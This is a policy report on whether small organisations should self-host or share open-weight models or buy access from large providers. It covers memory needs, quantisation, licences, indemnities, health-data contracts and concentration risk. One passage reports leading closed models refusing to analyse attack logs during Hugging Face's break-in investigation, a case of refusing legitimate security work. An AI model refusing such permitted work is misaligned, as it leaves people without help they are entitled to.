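# Self-hosted and shared open-weight AI models for small organisations, and the risk of depending on large providers

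## How open-weight models are run, and what a small organisation can choose between

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep their strongest models on computers they control and sell access. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the model itself. A model that people can use only through services its developer permits is a closed model. In this report, a large provider is a company that sells access to its own closed models.

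The obvious way for a charity or a clinic to use AI is to buy access from a large provider. Some people think this is dangerous, because a handful of companies can then raise prices, change terms or cut customers off. They argue that small organisations should run open-weight models themselves, alone or by sharing computers. Others answer that bought access is cheaper, better and safer, and some think developers should not publish the weights of the strongest models. Much of this disagreement depends on practical matters, which are hard to judge without knowing what running a model involves.

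### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusted little by little until the model predicted text well. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, turn an input into an output. The architecture is the plan of the calculation and takes up little space. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable software can run the model without asking the developer. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the file will give the same model next year as it does today.

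Models read and write text in tokens, units that are usually a short word or part of one. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the computer passes them through the weights to calculate a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. On every pass the processor has to read weights from memory, so models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have very fast memory of their own. ESIIL's *Where LLMs Live*, a guide from an environmental data science centre at the University of Colorado, gives the rule of thumb that inference is mostly about memory and training is mostly about computing power. An organisation that only wants to use a model therefore first needs to find out whether the weights fit in the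 available memory.

### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not strictly open source, although people often call them that. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), defines open weights as trained weights that the developer releases for anyone to download and run, and open source as those weights plus the training data and code, so that others can replicate, modify or study the model.

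Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot lawfully share, but must still describe it.

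Hardly any prominent release meets this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none of the sixteen includes the data recipe. Under its chart, Mozilla printed the ten-point definition for ordinary software, which has no data requirement, but the finding holds under the newer definition for AI, which does. Some other models are fully open. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) present two models from a Swiss public consortium, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and release the weights, data preparation, training code and recipes together. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers in capability.

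According to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), the Open Source Initiative's definition did not gain support, and it is probably better to measure the openness of each component separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) avoids the dispute over the definition by using a graded list that runs from fully closed to fully open.

Whether a developer releases its training data and code makes little day-to-day difference to a clinic that wants help drafting letters. The weights alone are enough to download the model, run it, and adjust its behaviour with some further training. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that openness still matters because, when a developer withholds data and code, its design decisions become everyone else's defaults, and users may be unable to audit or repair them fully. That is a fair point about trust,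 though few organisations without technical staff could audit a training set if they had one.

Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, warns that open-weight models carry a variety of licences, some of which restrict commercial use. Terms can also change between versions of the same model. GLM-5.2, a large model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, comes under the standard and very permissive MIT licence, but Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists its successor GLM-5.3 under a licence of its own.

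### How much memory a model takes

The arithmetic is simple. Computers store each parameter in a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

memory for the weights in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish model weights at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3, takes up 64 GB. It takes up 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits.

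A GPU with exactly 32 GB would still not run the 8-bit version, because the conversation also takes up memory. The software stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the reply so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations running at once. A question about a one-page letter adds little to it, but long documents and coding agents (programs that use a model to carry out many steps of software work in a row) add a lot. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes one developer at the manufacturer Pegatron whose self-hosted model took in about 900 million prompt tokens over 12,281 requests, an average of roughly 73,000 per request.

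GLM-5.2 is a good test of the rule because several people have documented what it takes to run, although there are now newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). For its 753 billion parameters at 4 bits each, the rule gives 377 GB. Peng and colleagues report approximately 465 GB for the weights they ran. Lorbus, who made another 4-bit copy and published it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports 459 GB in *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*.

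Part of the gap comes from the 4-bit format itself. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, too few for weights that range widely in size, so the format groups the weights in blocks of sixteen and stores an extra 8-bit number with each block to set its scale. This brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to about 424 GB. The rest of the gap comes from parts of the model that Lorbus kept at 16 bits or more because errors there tend to do more damage. These are the attention layers (which relate each token to the others), the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) and the first and last layers. Keeping about 4 per cent of the parameters at 16 bits would bring the total to 465 GB.

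A model this large does not fit in an ordinary office computer. Lorbus says that holding the weights takes at least six 96 GB GPUs, and recommends eight to leave space for long conversations. Peng and colleagues used four larger data-centre GPUs.

### Quantisation, mixture-of-experts models and batching

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits in less memory, possibly with some loss of quality. The loss depends on how few bits are used and how carefully the conversion is done. NVIDIA (2026) compared its own 4-bit GLM-5.2 with an 8-bit version on five benchmarks and found every score within about a point. Three of the five scores rose slightly, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise. However, NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this format because it sells the chips the format runs on, and Peng and colleagues point out that good benchmark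 results do not show how a model will perform in long agentic tasks, where small errors compound. Copies quantised by others may be less thoroughly tested. Lorbus ran no benchmarks on one such copy, and estimates its quality at 92 to 96 per cent of NVIDIA's recipe based on the steps left out. Two downloads with nearly the same name can therefore behave differently.

The bit count on a label can also understate how much memory a model needs. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a guide from a company that makes tools for running models locally, covers a newer model with 320 billion parameters. The model's 3-bit version runs on machines with 128 GB, close to the 120 GB that the rule gives. By the same rule, the "1-bit" version should need 40 GB, but Unsloth says it needs 102 GB, presumably because much of the model stays at higher precision.

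A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. Most of its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.2 has 256 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token, according to *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, lukealonso's page for a 4-bit copy of the model. It uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters on any one token. This makes the model much faster than its size suggests, since the processor has far less to read and calculate at each step. The file is no smaller, however, and all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

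Batching means processing several users' requests together on one machine. A processor serving one person must read the weights from memory for each token, but does only a modest amount of arithmetic each time. If twenty people are waiting, it can read a set of weights once and apply it to all twenty requests, so total output rises greatly while each person waits only a little longer. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches, because different tokens use different experts. Each conversation also needs its own space in the cache, which limits how many fit. Batching is the main technical reason a busy machine produces tokens more cheaply than a quiet one. The saving depends on utilisation, the share of a machine's possible output that people use, and a single small office will struggle to keep it high.

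### Five arrangements

Here, "small organisation" means a charity, clinic, newsroom, local authority or firm with little or no dedicated technical staff. Headcount matters less, because a ten-person software company may find it easy to run a model, while a care provider with three hundred employees may have nobody who has ever managed a server.

Such an organisation has five ways to use a capable model.

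| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who can switch it off | Who can see misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Hosted open-weight service | The hosting company | The hosting company, but other hosts may offer the same model | The hosting company, if it looks |
| Self-hosting | The organisation | The organisation, and the landlord if the machine is rented | The organisation alone |
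| Shared server | Whoever runs the server for the group | The operator, or the members who fund it | The operator |
| Distributed inference | Members' computers, each handling part of the work | No single member, but it fails if too many leave | Nobody has a full view by default |

With a large provider, the organisation signs up, pays by the token or by subscription, and leaves the rest to the provider. ESIIL calls this the fastest and simplest path but names dependency as its drawback, because the provider controls the model, pricing, uptime and data retention rules.

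A hosted open-weight service is a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access by the token. To the user, it feels much like a closed-model service. But any company with the hardware and a suitable licence can offer the same weights, so a customer who has a problem with one host can often move to another and keep the model, though the new host may run a different quantised copy. The customer's data still go to an outside company.

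Self-hosting means running the model on computers the organisation owns or rents and controls. Renting a GPU in a data centre counts, which is why the table mentions a landlord. Self-hosting gives the organisation the most control but also takes the most work, which ESIIL says includes hardware, drivers, security, user access, backups, monitoring and upgrades. ESIIL distinguishes running a model once as a demonstration from hosting it as a service that colleagues expect to keep working. Low use also makes the hardware expensive for what it produces.

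A shared server is one machine or cluster that runs a model for several organisations, which split the cost. Universities already do something similar for their research groups. Sharing means the hardware sits idle less and one administrator can serve everybody, but the members have to trust that administrator with their data and agree on how much each may use.

Distributed inference splits a model across members' separate computers instead of running it on a central machine. Each computer holds part of the weights and passes intermediate results to the others over the internet, so together they can run a model too large for any one of them. When one organisation submits a question, the other members' computers process streams of numbers from which those members cannot easily tell what the work is for.

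### Concentration risk

Concentration risk is the risk that many users are harmed at once because they depend on the same few suppliers. A broken server at one clinic affects only that clinic, but if a thousand clinics use the same provider and it fails or changes its terms, they are all affected at once and nobody nearby can help. Xu and colleagues give this risk as the reason for building Apertus, which they offer as an alternative to "dependence on a few providers".

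Open weights reduce that dependence but do not remove it. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads from the site, so a flaw in a popular model would appear in many places. Control over access to the models is also becoming more concentrated. Gillin reports that in August 2026 the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models through a single interface, and that in September NVIDIA paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face. An organisation that downloads NVIDIA's 4-bit GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and runs it on the NVIDIA chips the format requires relies on one company for the file, the download site and the hardware. Its downloaded copy would keep working if NVIDIA closed the site, but getting the next model or a replacement GPU would be harder.

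## The case for owning or sharing the means to run AI models

The people who want small organisations to run their own models have little else in common. They include a civic-technology charity, human rights campaigners, the maker of the Firefox browser, a security engineer who wants nothing to do with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a start-up trying to build a computing cooperative. None of them sets out the whole argument, but put together it goes roughly like this:

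1. A few companies control access to the strongest AI models.
2. These companies can withdraw a model, raise its price or change how it behaves, and their customers cannot stop them.
3. Nobody can take back weights that an organisation has downloaded.
4. Open-weight models are now good enough for most of what small organisations want to do.
5. Groups too small to buy the hardware alone can share it.
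6. An organisation should not have to depend on a company that can cut it off, if there is a workable alternative.

So small organisations should be able to run their own models, alone or together.

All the premises except the last appear to be factual claims. The last is a value judgement, and someone could accept the others and still reject it. Many people, for example, rent an office they could afford to buy. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because it is only that small organisations should be *able* to run models, which mostly requires that weights stay available and usable. Whether a particular clinic should run one depends on what the clinic is worried about.

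### How well the factual premises hold up

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan supports the claim that a few companies control access to AI models with an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. It found that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' production use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software call a model. The estimate covers American companies, not charities, and Kostanyan works for Reflection, which signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, but people who sign up to a service for switching between models are not typical users either. For the premise to hold, only the strongest models need to be controlled by a few companies, and the evidence for that is better.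 The top four models on the general capability index that Mozilla used were all closed on 1 September.

Hardly anyone disputes that providers can withdraw a model, though people disagree about how often this happens and how much harm it does. John Dickerson, chief executive of the software company Mozilla.ai, says in *Sovereign AI*, "They can turn off access to things. And they do." In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. The founders of co/core, a small network for sharing computers, wrote on the blog of their company, Graze, that "the permission disappeared", and presented co/core as a response.

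Nobody can take back a downloaded file, but the right to use it is less secure. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that the licence for Meta's Llama models is explicitly revocable, so an organisation could lose the legal right to use a model that still runs. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 has no revocation clause. Downloading a model also doesn't guarantee access to its successor, since any developer can stop releasing weights.

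The best open model nearly matches the closed leaders, but most offices could not run it. Mozilla puts it three points behind the top closed model, at 60 per cent of the price. Micah Lee (2026), in *Just say no to OpenAI and Anthropic*, estimates the lag at about four months and adds, "Four months is nothing." But these comparisons use the largest open models. By Mozilla's count, the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that runs on one GPU scores twenty-three below. A weaker model may still be good enough, depending on the work. mySociety (2025), a British charity that runs websites for contacting politicians and requesting public records, reports in *Running open LLM models* that it got useful results from a model with only 7 billion parameters on a laptop. The charity found the model slower and "more fiddly" than OpenAI's service, and had to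 write more detailed prompts.

The claim about sharing has the least evidence behind it. Dickerson points to SETI@home and Folding@home, projects in which volunteers lent their computers to scientists, and to a 72-billion-parameter model that a company called Covenant trained on decentralised machines in March 2026. These examples show that people can pool computers for one big job, but answering a caseworker's question within seconds every working day is a rather different task. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, also finds that the gap between the promise of shared AI and the reality of concentration is widest for computing power. Public programmes in the United States and Europe supply large-scale computing power, but their users are far from governing them.

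### Six different reasons

People who argue for owning or sharing the means to run AI models have at least six different concerns about dependence, though they present it as a single problem. An arrangement that fixes one may do nothing for another.

The simplest worry is that a tool the organisation relies on will vanish or become unaffordable. mySociety names both risks. Kostanyan compares dependence on a few closed labs to the US corn blight, in which one disease spread through a crop with too little variety. An organisation therefore needs a second way to get its work done, though it doesn't need to use it every day. Dickerson's minimum is being able to fall back on an open-weight model or a machine on the premises. A clinic that moves everything to one server of its own still has a single point of failure.

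Privacy places stricter demands on where a model runs. mySociety processed survey responses on its laptop because people include personal details even when asked not to, and it did not want those details to leave its own systems. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes the same case for dissidents, since a government can ask OpenAI or Anthropic for information on their users. *Beyond the Cloud* (2025) makes the privacy case for translators. Hardware that the organisation controls offers the most complete protection. Micah Lee also accepts services that use secure enclaves, sealed areas of a processor designed to prevent the company running the machine from reading what happens inside, though he admits they "aren't perfect".

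Sharing tends to make privacy worse. Graze warns people not to trust co/core with confidential work. An organisation may have to choose between keeping its data to itself and splitting the cost of a machine. Gladstein concedes that even purely local AI is "still in the early stages", because models small enough for a phone cannot power the assistants that activists need.

Other people mainly want control over how the model changes. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 threads from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. One member complained that a provider's unannounced updates had broken their workflows. Others wanted to remove refusals they found paternalistic. These are mostly enthusiasts with time to tinker, but small organisations can have similar needs. mySociety uses a version of Llama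 with further training to flag immigration correspondence on its public records site. Kostanyan reports that in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, the leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead. Renting a machine gives an organisation the same control over the model version as owning one. A hosted open-weight service is less reliable for this, since the host decides which versions to keep.

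Customers can gain bargaining power without buying servers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, recalls in *Owners, not renters* that Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95 per cent of the browser market and fell to 55 per cent within a few years of Firefox appearing. He argues that open alternatives have to exist because "that keeps everyone honest". If he is right, organisations benefit from being able to leave their provider even if they never do. One charity's threat to leave will not change a large company's prices, so the effect depends on many customers being able to switch. Each of them needs software that makes it easy to swap models, and perhaps an account with a hosted service.

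Another reason to own or share models is to fit them to small languages and local needs. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," Krikorian writes. Tech Policy Press describes Māori efforts to keep large technology companies from using their language data for other people's benefit. In *Openness in AI development*, Giandana Gigena (2026) of the digital rights group Access Now presents openness as a way to increase people's agency over AI. In a statement to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, Access Now asked for "meaningful openness" with poorer and less powerful countries in mind, balanced with necessary safeguards.

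These are good reasons to let communities build and adapt models and keep hold of their data, but weaker reasons for a charity to download a large general model, which may handle the language in question very poorly. Some forum members in Lee, Howison and colleagues' study thought closed models handled a range of languages better, although that was before Apertus, which interests mySociety because its developers trained it on more languages. Language and culture also seem to be a less common motive than control over data. The Linux Foundation's *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI* reports a survey in which 72 per cent of respondents gave control over data as a reason for interest in sovereign AI (roughly, AI under one's own control), and 31 per cent gave cultural alignment.

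Finally, some people object to the companies themselves. Micah Lee wants to use language models "without financially supporting deranged oligarchs", and thinks it is undemocratic that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets the less restricted versions. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026) quotes Devin Gaffney of co/core, who hopes people will cooperate "to yeet margins from huge companies". Evidence about price or quality cannot refute this objection, since a person can sensibly pay more to avoid funding something they oppose. Any arrangement that sends no money to these companies will satisfy it.

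It is hard to decide which companies those are. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, co-wrote the July letter in favour of open weights. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, argues that open weights help spread AI leadership across "companies, institutions and communities". The cooperative's founders want something similar, but Huang made the argument while announcing NVIDIA's takeover of Hugging Face. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both camps in the industry and thinks their rival letters "point toward the same future". Open weights offer a lot to someone who objects to OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, but rather less to someone who objects to very large technology companies in general.

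### Whether renting counts as independence

Supporters disagree most about renting. Kostanyan describes open weights as the difference between renting and owning, yet counts a model on an organisation's "own hardware or cloud" as owned. Micah Lee is content with hosted open-weight services when privacy isn't a great concern, because "it's easy to switch". He recommends Z.ai's GLM models but advises readers never to send the company their data. mySociety kept personal data on a laptop but rented a GPU through Hugging Face for about $0.80 an hour for a task involving public parliamentary debates.

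Graze wants people to share machines they already own "instead of renting from a handful of giant providers". Tan and colleagues object to renting for a different reason. They argue that most open models in use depend on short-lived commercial hosting or on terms that a company can revoke, and that "access is not governance". They compare open models to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers must hire a guide to find one. They want governments, universities and non-profits to provide the guide, and don't conclude that every charity should buy a server. A charity that used such a public service would still depend on someone else's machine, but the provider would be accountable to the public.

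The case for owning or sharing the means to run AI models depends largely on whether independence means relying on nobody or being able to leave a provider. Relying on nobody is unrealistic. Brookings (2026) concludes that control of every layer of AI is infeasible for almost any country, let alone a care provider. An opinion article in Fortune (2025) gives the example of a European lab that keeps its weights in a French data centre full of American hardware and software, and calls this sort of ownership "a repackaged dependency".

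*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) concludes that running models locally reduces dependence on cloud companies but gives more influence to chip makers, download sites and the people who maintain the software. The study examined 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run models on their own machines. Individual volunteers made about 65 per cent of the changes in the early months and about 30 per cent by 2026. In February 2026 the core team became employees of Hugging Face.

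mySociety's two experiments show how this happens. The one on the laptop used llama.cpp and the rented one used Hugging Face's servers, so both now lead back to a company that NVIDIA has agreed to buy. According to Lee, Li and Widder, Hugging Face had earlier reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA to avoid having one dominant investor. Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and every kind of chip. If that promise fails, anyone may still copy the llama.cpp code and carry on developing it under its MIT licence. Customers of a closed model have no equivalent option.

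Being able to leave a provider is the more useful standard, and hosted services meet it only some of the time. Organisations can switch hosts for popular models, but mySociety found no service that sold OLMo-2, a fully open model, by the token, and had to rent a whole GPU. An organisation that picks an unusual model for its open training data, or because it works well in a language with few speakers, may therefore find it harder to move. Switching would also not help if a government order reached all hosts at once. Only organisations that had already downloaded the weights and had somewhere of their own to run them could then keep using the models, assuming this was still legal.

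## The case for buying access from large providers

Someone can accept that providers sometimes cut customers off and still think a small organisation should buy from them. On this view, dependence is one drawback among several, and self-hosting replaces it with problems that a charity or clinic is less able to handle.

Some of those costs depend on scale. A provider with customers in every time zone can keep its GPUs busy day and night. An office open 40 hours a week would leave its own server idle 76 per cent of the time, even if staff used it constantly during those hours. How much money that wastes depends on the hardware and the workload, but the provider starts with a large advantage.

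The skills needed to self-host a model are also scarce. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) says that matching the efficiency of a hosted frontier model, with the reliability an application needs, takes people who can manage GPUs and keep the model fast under load. Falconer, a vice-president at the data company Confluent, compares self-hosting to running open-source software, which most organisations pay someone else to do unless the software is central to their business.

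Providers also have the best models, and the difference shows in office work. Mozilla reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional tasks graded by experts. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time. The gap was wider on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 per cent. A caseworker with a very long file would notice that gap, but someone who wants a polite reply to a parking complaint would not. Dhruv Amin, a software founder whom Gillin interviewed, considers it excessive to use a frontier model for every task.

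### What providers promise in writing

Large providers also accept legal duties that no one owes to a person who downloads an open-weight model. The best known is indemnity for copyright claims, a promise to cover the cost if someone sues the customer. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their use of its models, or the text the models produce, violates someone's intellectual property. This includes claims about the data Anthropic used to train the models.

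Suppose a charity spends $1,200 a year on Anthropic's models, and a publisher sues because a leaflet the charity generated with them closely resembles one of the publisher's. Anthropic would choose the lawyers, run the defence and pay any judgment, with no cap on the amount. If instead the leaflet gave the wrong dose of a medicine and a reader was hurt, the charity could recover at most $1,200 from Anthropic, which supplies its output "as is" and generally limits other liability to the past twelve months' fees.

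Even the copyright indemnity has exceptions. Anthropic won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes to the text, from material the customer put in, or from combining the output with other companies' technology or content. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer a similar indemnity to API and Enterprise customers, but not where the customer modified the output. Read literally, that excludes any letter staff edited before sending, and staff ought to edit what a model drafts. The clause on output does not mention ChatGPT Business, the shared workspace that a small office might well choose.

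The value of this protection is hard to estimate. The law firm Cooley notes in an August 2026 guide that current copyright lawsuits over training mostly involve model developers, not the organisations that use the models. A small charity is therefore unlikely to need the indemnity, though one lawsuit could ruin the charity.

Security certification is more useful from day to day. In a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 27701 is its counterpart for privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the API and ChatGPT Enterprise under all three, and ChatGPT Business under two. Anthropic has SOC 2 and ISO 27001. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also describes a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. When a funder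 asks a charity how it protects personal data, the charity can point to an audit that it could not have afforded to commission. The audit covers only the provider's systems, so the charity is still responsible for its own security, including how staff store passwords.

Health data call for a further contract. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic that passes patient records to an outside company generally needs a business associate agreement, which binds that company to protect them. Both providers offer one, with conditions that are easy to miss:

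- Anthropic covers its API and Enterprise plans, but an Enterprise customer has to activate the protection itself. The agreement covers only the one organisation that accepted it, so a group of clinics could not share one clinic's agreement. Connectors to Gmail and Google Drive fall outside it.
- To use Fable 5, the clinic must let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*.
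- OpenAI offers no such agreement for ChatGPT Business, and warns API customers that signing one does not by itself make their application compliant.

A clinic that runs a model in its own building needs no agreement of this kind with the developer, who never sees the records, but it has to do the work itself. Besides running the server, a self-hoster has to add safeguards against inappropriate content, fix vulnerabilities, and meet the rules on privacy, cybersecurity and reporting breaches, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*. It may also have no one to share liability with when the model's output is harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory. Before starting, Cooley advises, the organisation should check that the licence allows the intended use, find out who made and modified the weights, look for trade restrictions on the developer, and plan for the licence to change. In a care provider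 with no technical staff, all this would probably fall to whoever already looks after the office equipment.

This is the best argument against self-hosting, but a weaker one for closed models. Cooley notes that companies which host open-weight models may also offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. Falconer thinks most enterprises should use such hosts, and names Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten. Using an open-weight model doesn't prevent a host from signing a health-data agreement or paying for an audit, but a customer would have to check each host's terms.

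### What developers say about putting models to work

The survey evidence seems at first to favour closed models. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But 51 per cent of those using open models ran them in production (real use, as opposed to trials), compared with 63 per cent of those using closed models.

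Mozilla also published the obstacles that 1,411 of the developers named:

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

A provider handles all of the top four for its customers, at least in part. But none of the four troubled more than about a quarter of developers, and the differences between them are too small for us to rank them with much confidence.

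Mozilla promotes open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate a gap that counts against them, and the gap is easy to believe. Its explanation deserves more suspicion, because Mozilla wants investment in open tools and would hope to find that immature tools, rather than the models, are to blame.

SlashData supports this explanation by comparing companies of different sizes. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54 per cent at firms with 2 to 50 employees to 73 per cent at firms with more than 1,000. For open models it rises only from 53 to 57 per cent. SlashData argues that if the problem were a lack of money or expertise, large firms would have overcome it. That is plausible, but half the developers use both kinds of model. A large firm might run a closed model in production while experimenting with an open one simply because it already has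 a contract for the closed model.

The survey is weak evidence about small organisations. At firms with 50 employees or fewer, the figures are 54 and 53 per cent, a difference too small for a survey of this size to distinguish from zero. The 12-point gap comes mostly from larger companies. These small firms also employ professional developers, which most charities and clinics do not, and the survey presumably counts developers who use an open model through a hosted service as open-model users too. It therefore shows which tasks come with using open models, but not that small organisations will fail at them more often.

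Another figure from Mozilla's report may be more relevant. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that AI projects reach production 67 per cent of the time with support from an established vendor and 33 per cent of the time when an organisation builds everything in-house. Organisations that buy support may have simpler projects or bigger budgets, so support probably does not explain the whole difference. To the extent that it does, it is a reason to get outside help, which an organisation that hosts open-weight models could also provide.

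### Using a second provider as insurance

None of these contracts does much to reduce a buyer's dependence on the provider. Anthropic's terms let the company end the agreement or raise its published prices on 30 days' notice. It can also suspend a customer's access if the law forbids the service, if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses that a suspension causes, so a buyer who wants continuity has to arrange it separately.

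Supporters of buying access answer that avoiding dependence on a single provider is cheap. Falconer thinks the real risk is becoming so tied to one provider that switching is too costly, and cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 37 per cent of enterprises had five or more models in production. A small organisation could spread its risk on a smaller scale by opening accounts with two providers, keeping its prompts and documents in its own files, and holding a reserve account with a hosted open-weight service. Accounts that charge by the token cost little when they aren't used.

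Keeping everything portable takes some discipline, because the most convenient features tend to tie customers to one provider. An office might build its routine work into a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that runs on OpenAI's service. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any GPT at any time, for any reason, without notice. Agents have a similar problem with the harness, the software around the model that lets it remember things and take actions. Shrivastava describes an independent harness that beat an AI company's own by almost 22 points on a coding benchmark. Within two months, the company had tuned its harness to its newest model and overtaken the independent one. The tools that work best with a model may therefore be the hardest to move to another provider.

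How much a second provider helps depends on whether the two fail for separate reasons. Suppose each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or less than an hour a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, both are down together for about nine hours a year. A third provider with the same shared cause would hardly reduce that.

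| What goes wrong | Does a second large provider help? | Does a hosted open-weight service help? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider has an outage | Yes | Yes |
| One provider raises prices or retires a model | Yes, unless its rivals do the same | Yes |
| One provider closes the customer's account | Yes, unless both forbid the same activity | Often, depending on the host's rules |
| A government order stops one company's models | Yes | Yes |
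| A government order covers all US AI companies | No, if both are American | Only if the order does not reach the host |
| A cloud company that both providers rely on fails | No | Only if the host uses a different one |
| The office loses its internet connection | No | No |

The June 2026 order was of the narrower kind. Shrivastava reports that it made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for about 20 days. A customer with a working OpenAI account could have kept working. For a single incident like this, a second provider offers good protection and is far less trouble than running a server.

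An order covering all US firms would be different, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. The reserve might also fail, since Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten are American too. An order aimed at the strongest closed models might not affect those three hosts. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing frontier models do not apply to open-weight ones. But Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. A customer worried about this would do better to choose a host outside the United States and check whose data centres that host uses.

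An organisation that uses models from different companies may still depend on a single supplier, which can be hard to spot. For example, one that buys both Gemini and Anthropic's models through Google's cloud would lose access to both if it lost its account there. A routing service such as OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, but it also becomes a single point of failure if the customer has no direct account with any provider.

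A clinic also has to set up its backup provider before it needs one. OpenAI's self-service health-data agreement requires an established history of API use, and OpenAI tells customers who don't yet qualify to try again in a few days or send an email. A clinic that opened its backup account on the day its main provider failed might have access to a working model but not be able to lawfully send it patient records.

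## The case for limiting the release of the most capable weights

A clinic deciding whether to buy access to a model or run its own mostly weighs the risks to itself. But it can run its own only if a developer has published the weights, and anyone else can then use them too. Some people therefore think developers should withhold the weights of the most capable models or delay their release, even if this leaves small organisations with fewer models to choose from.

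### Why publishing weights differs from selling access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the argument, starts from the fact that nobody can take back a release: "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize." A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix or withdraw the model for every customer at once. If the weights are public, the developer can only ask download sites to remove the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else kept, just as a charity can keep using its own copy whatever its supplier does.

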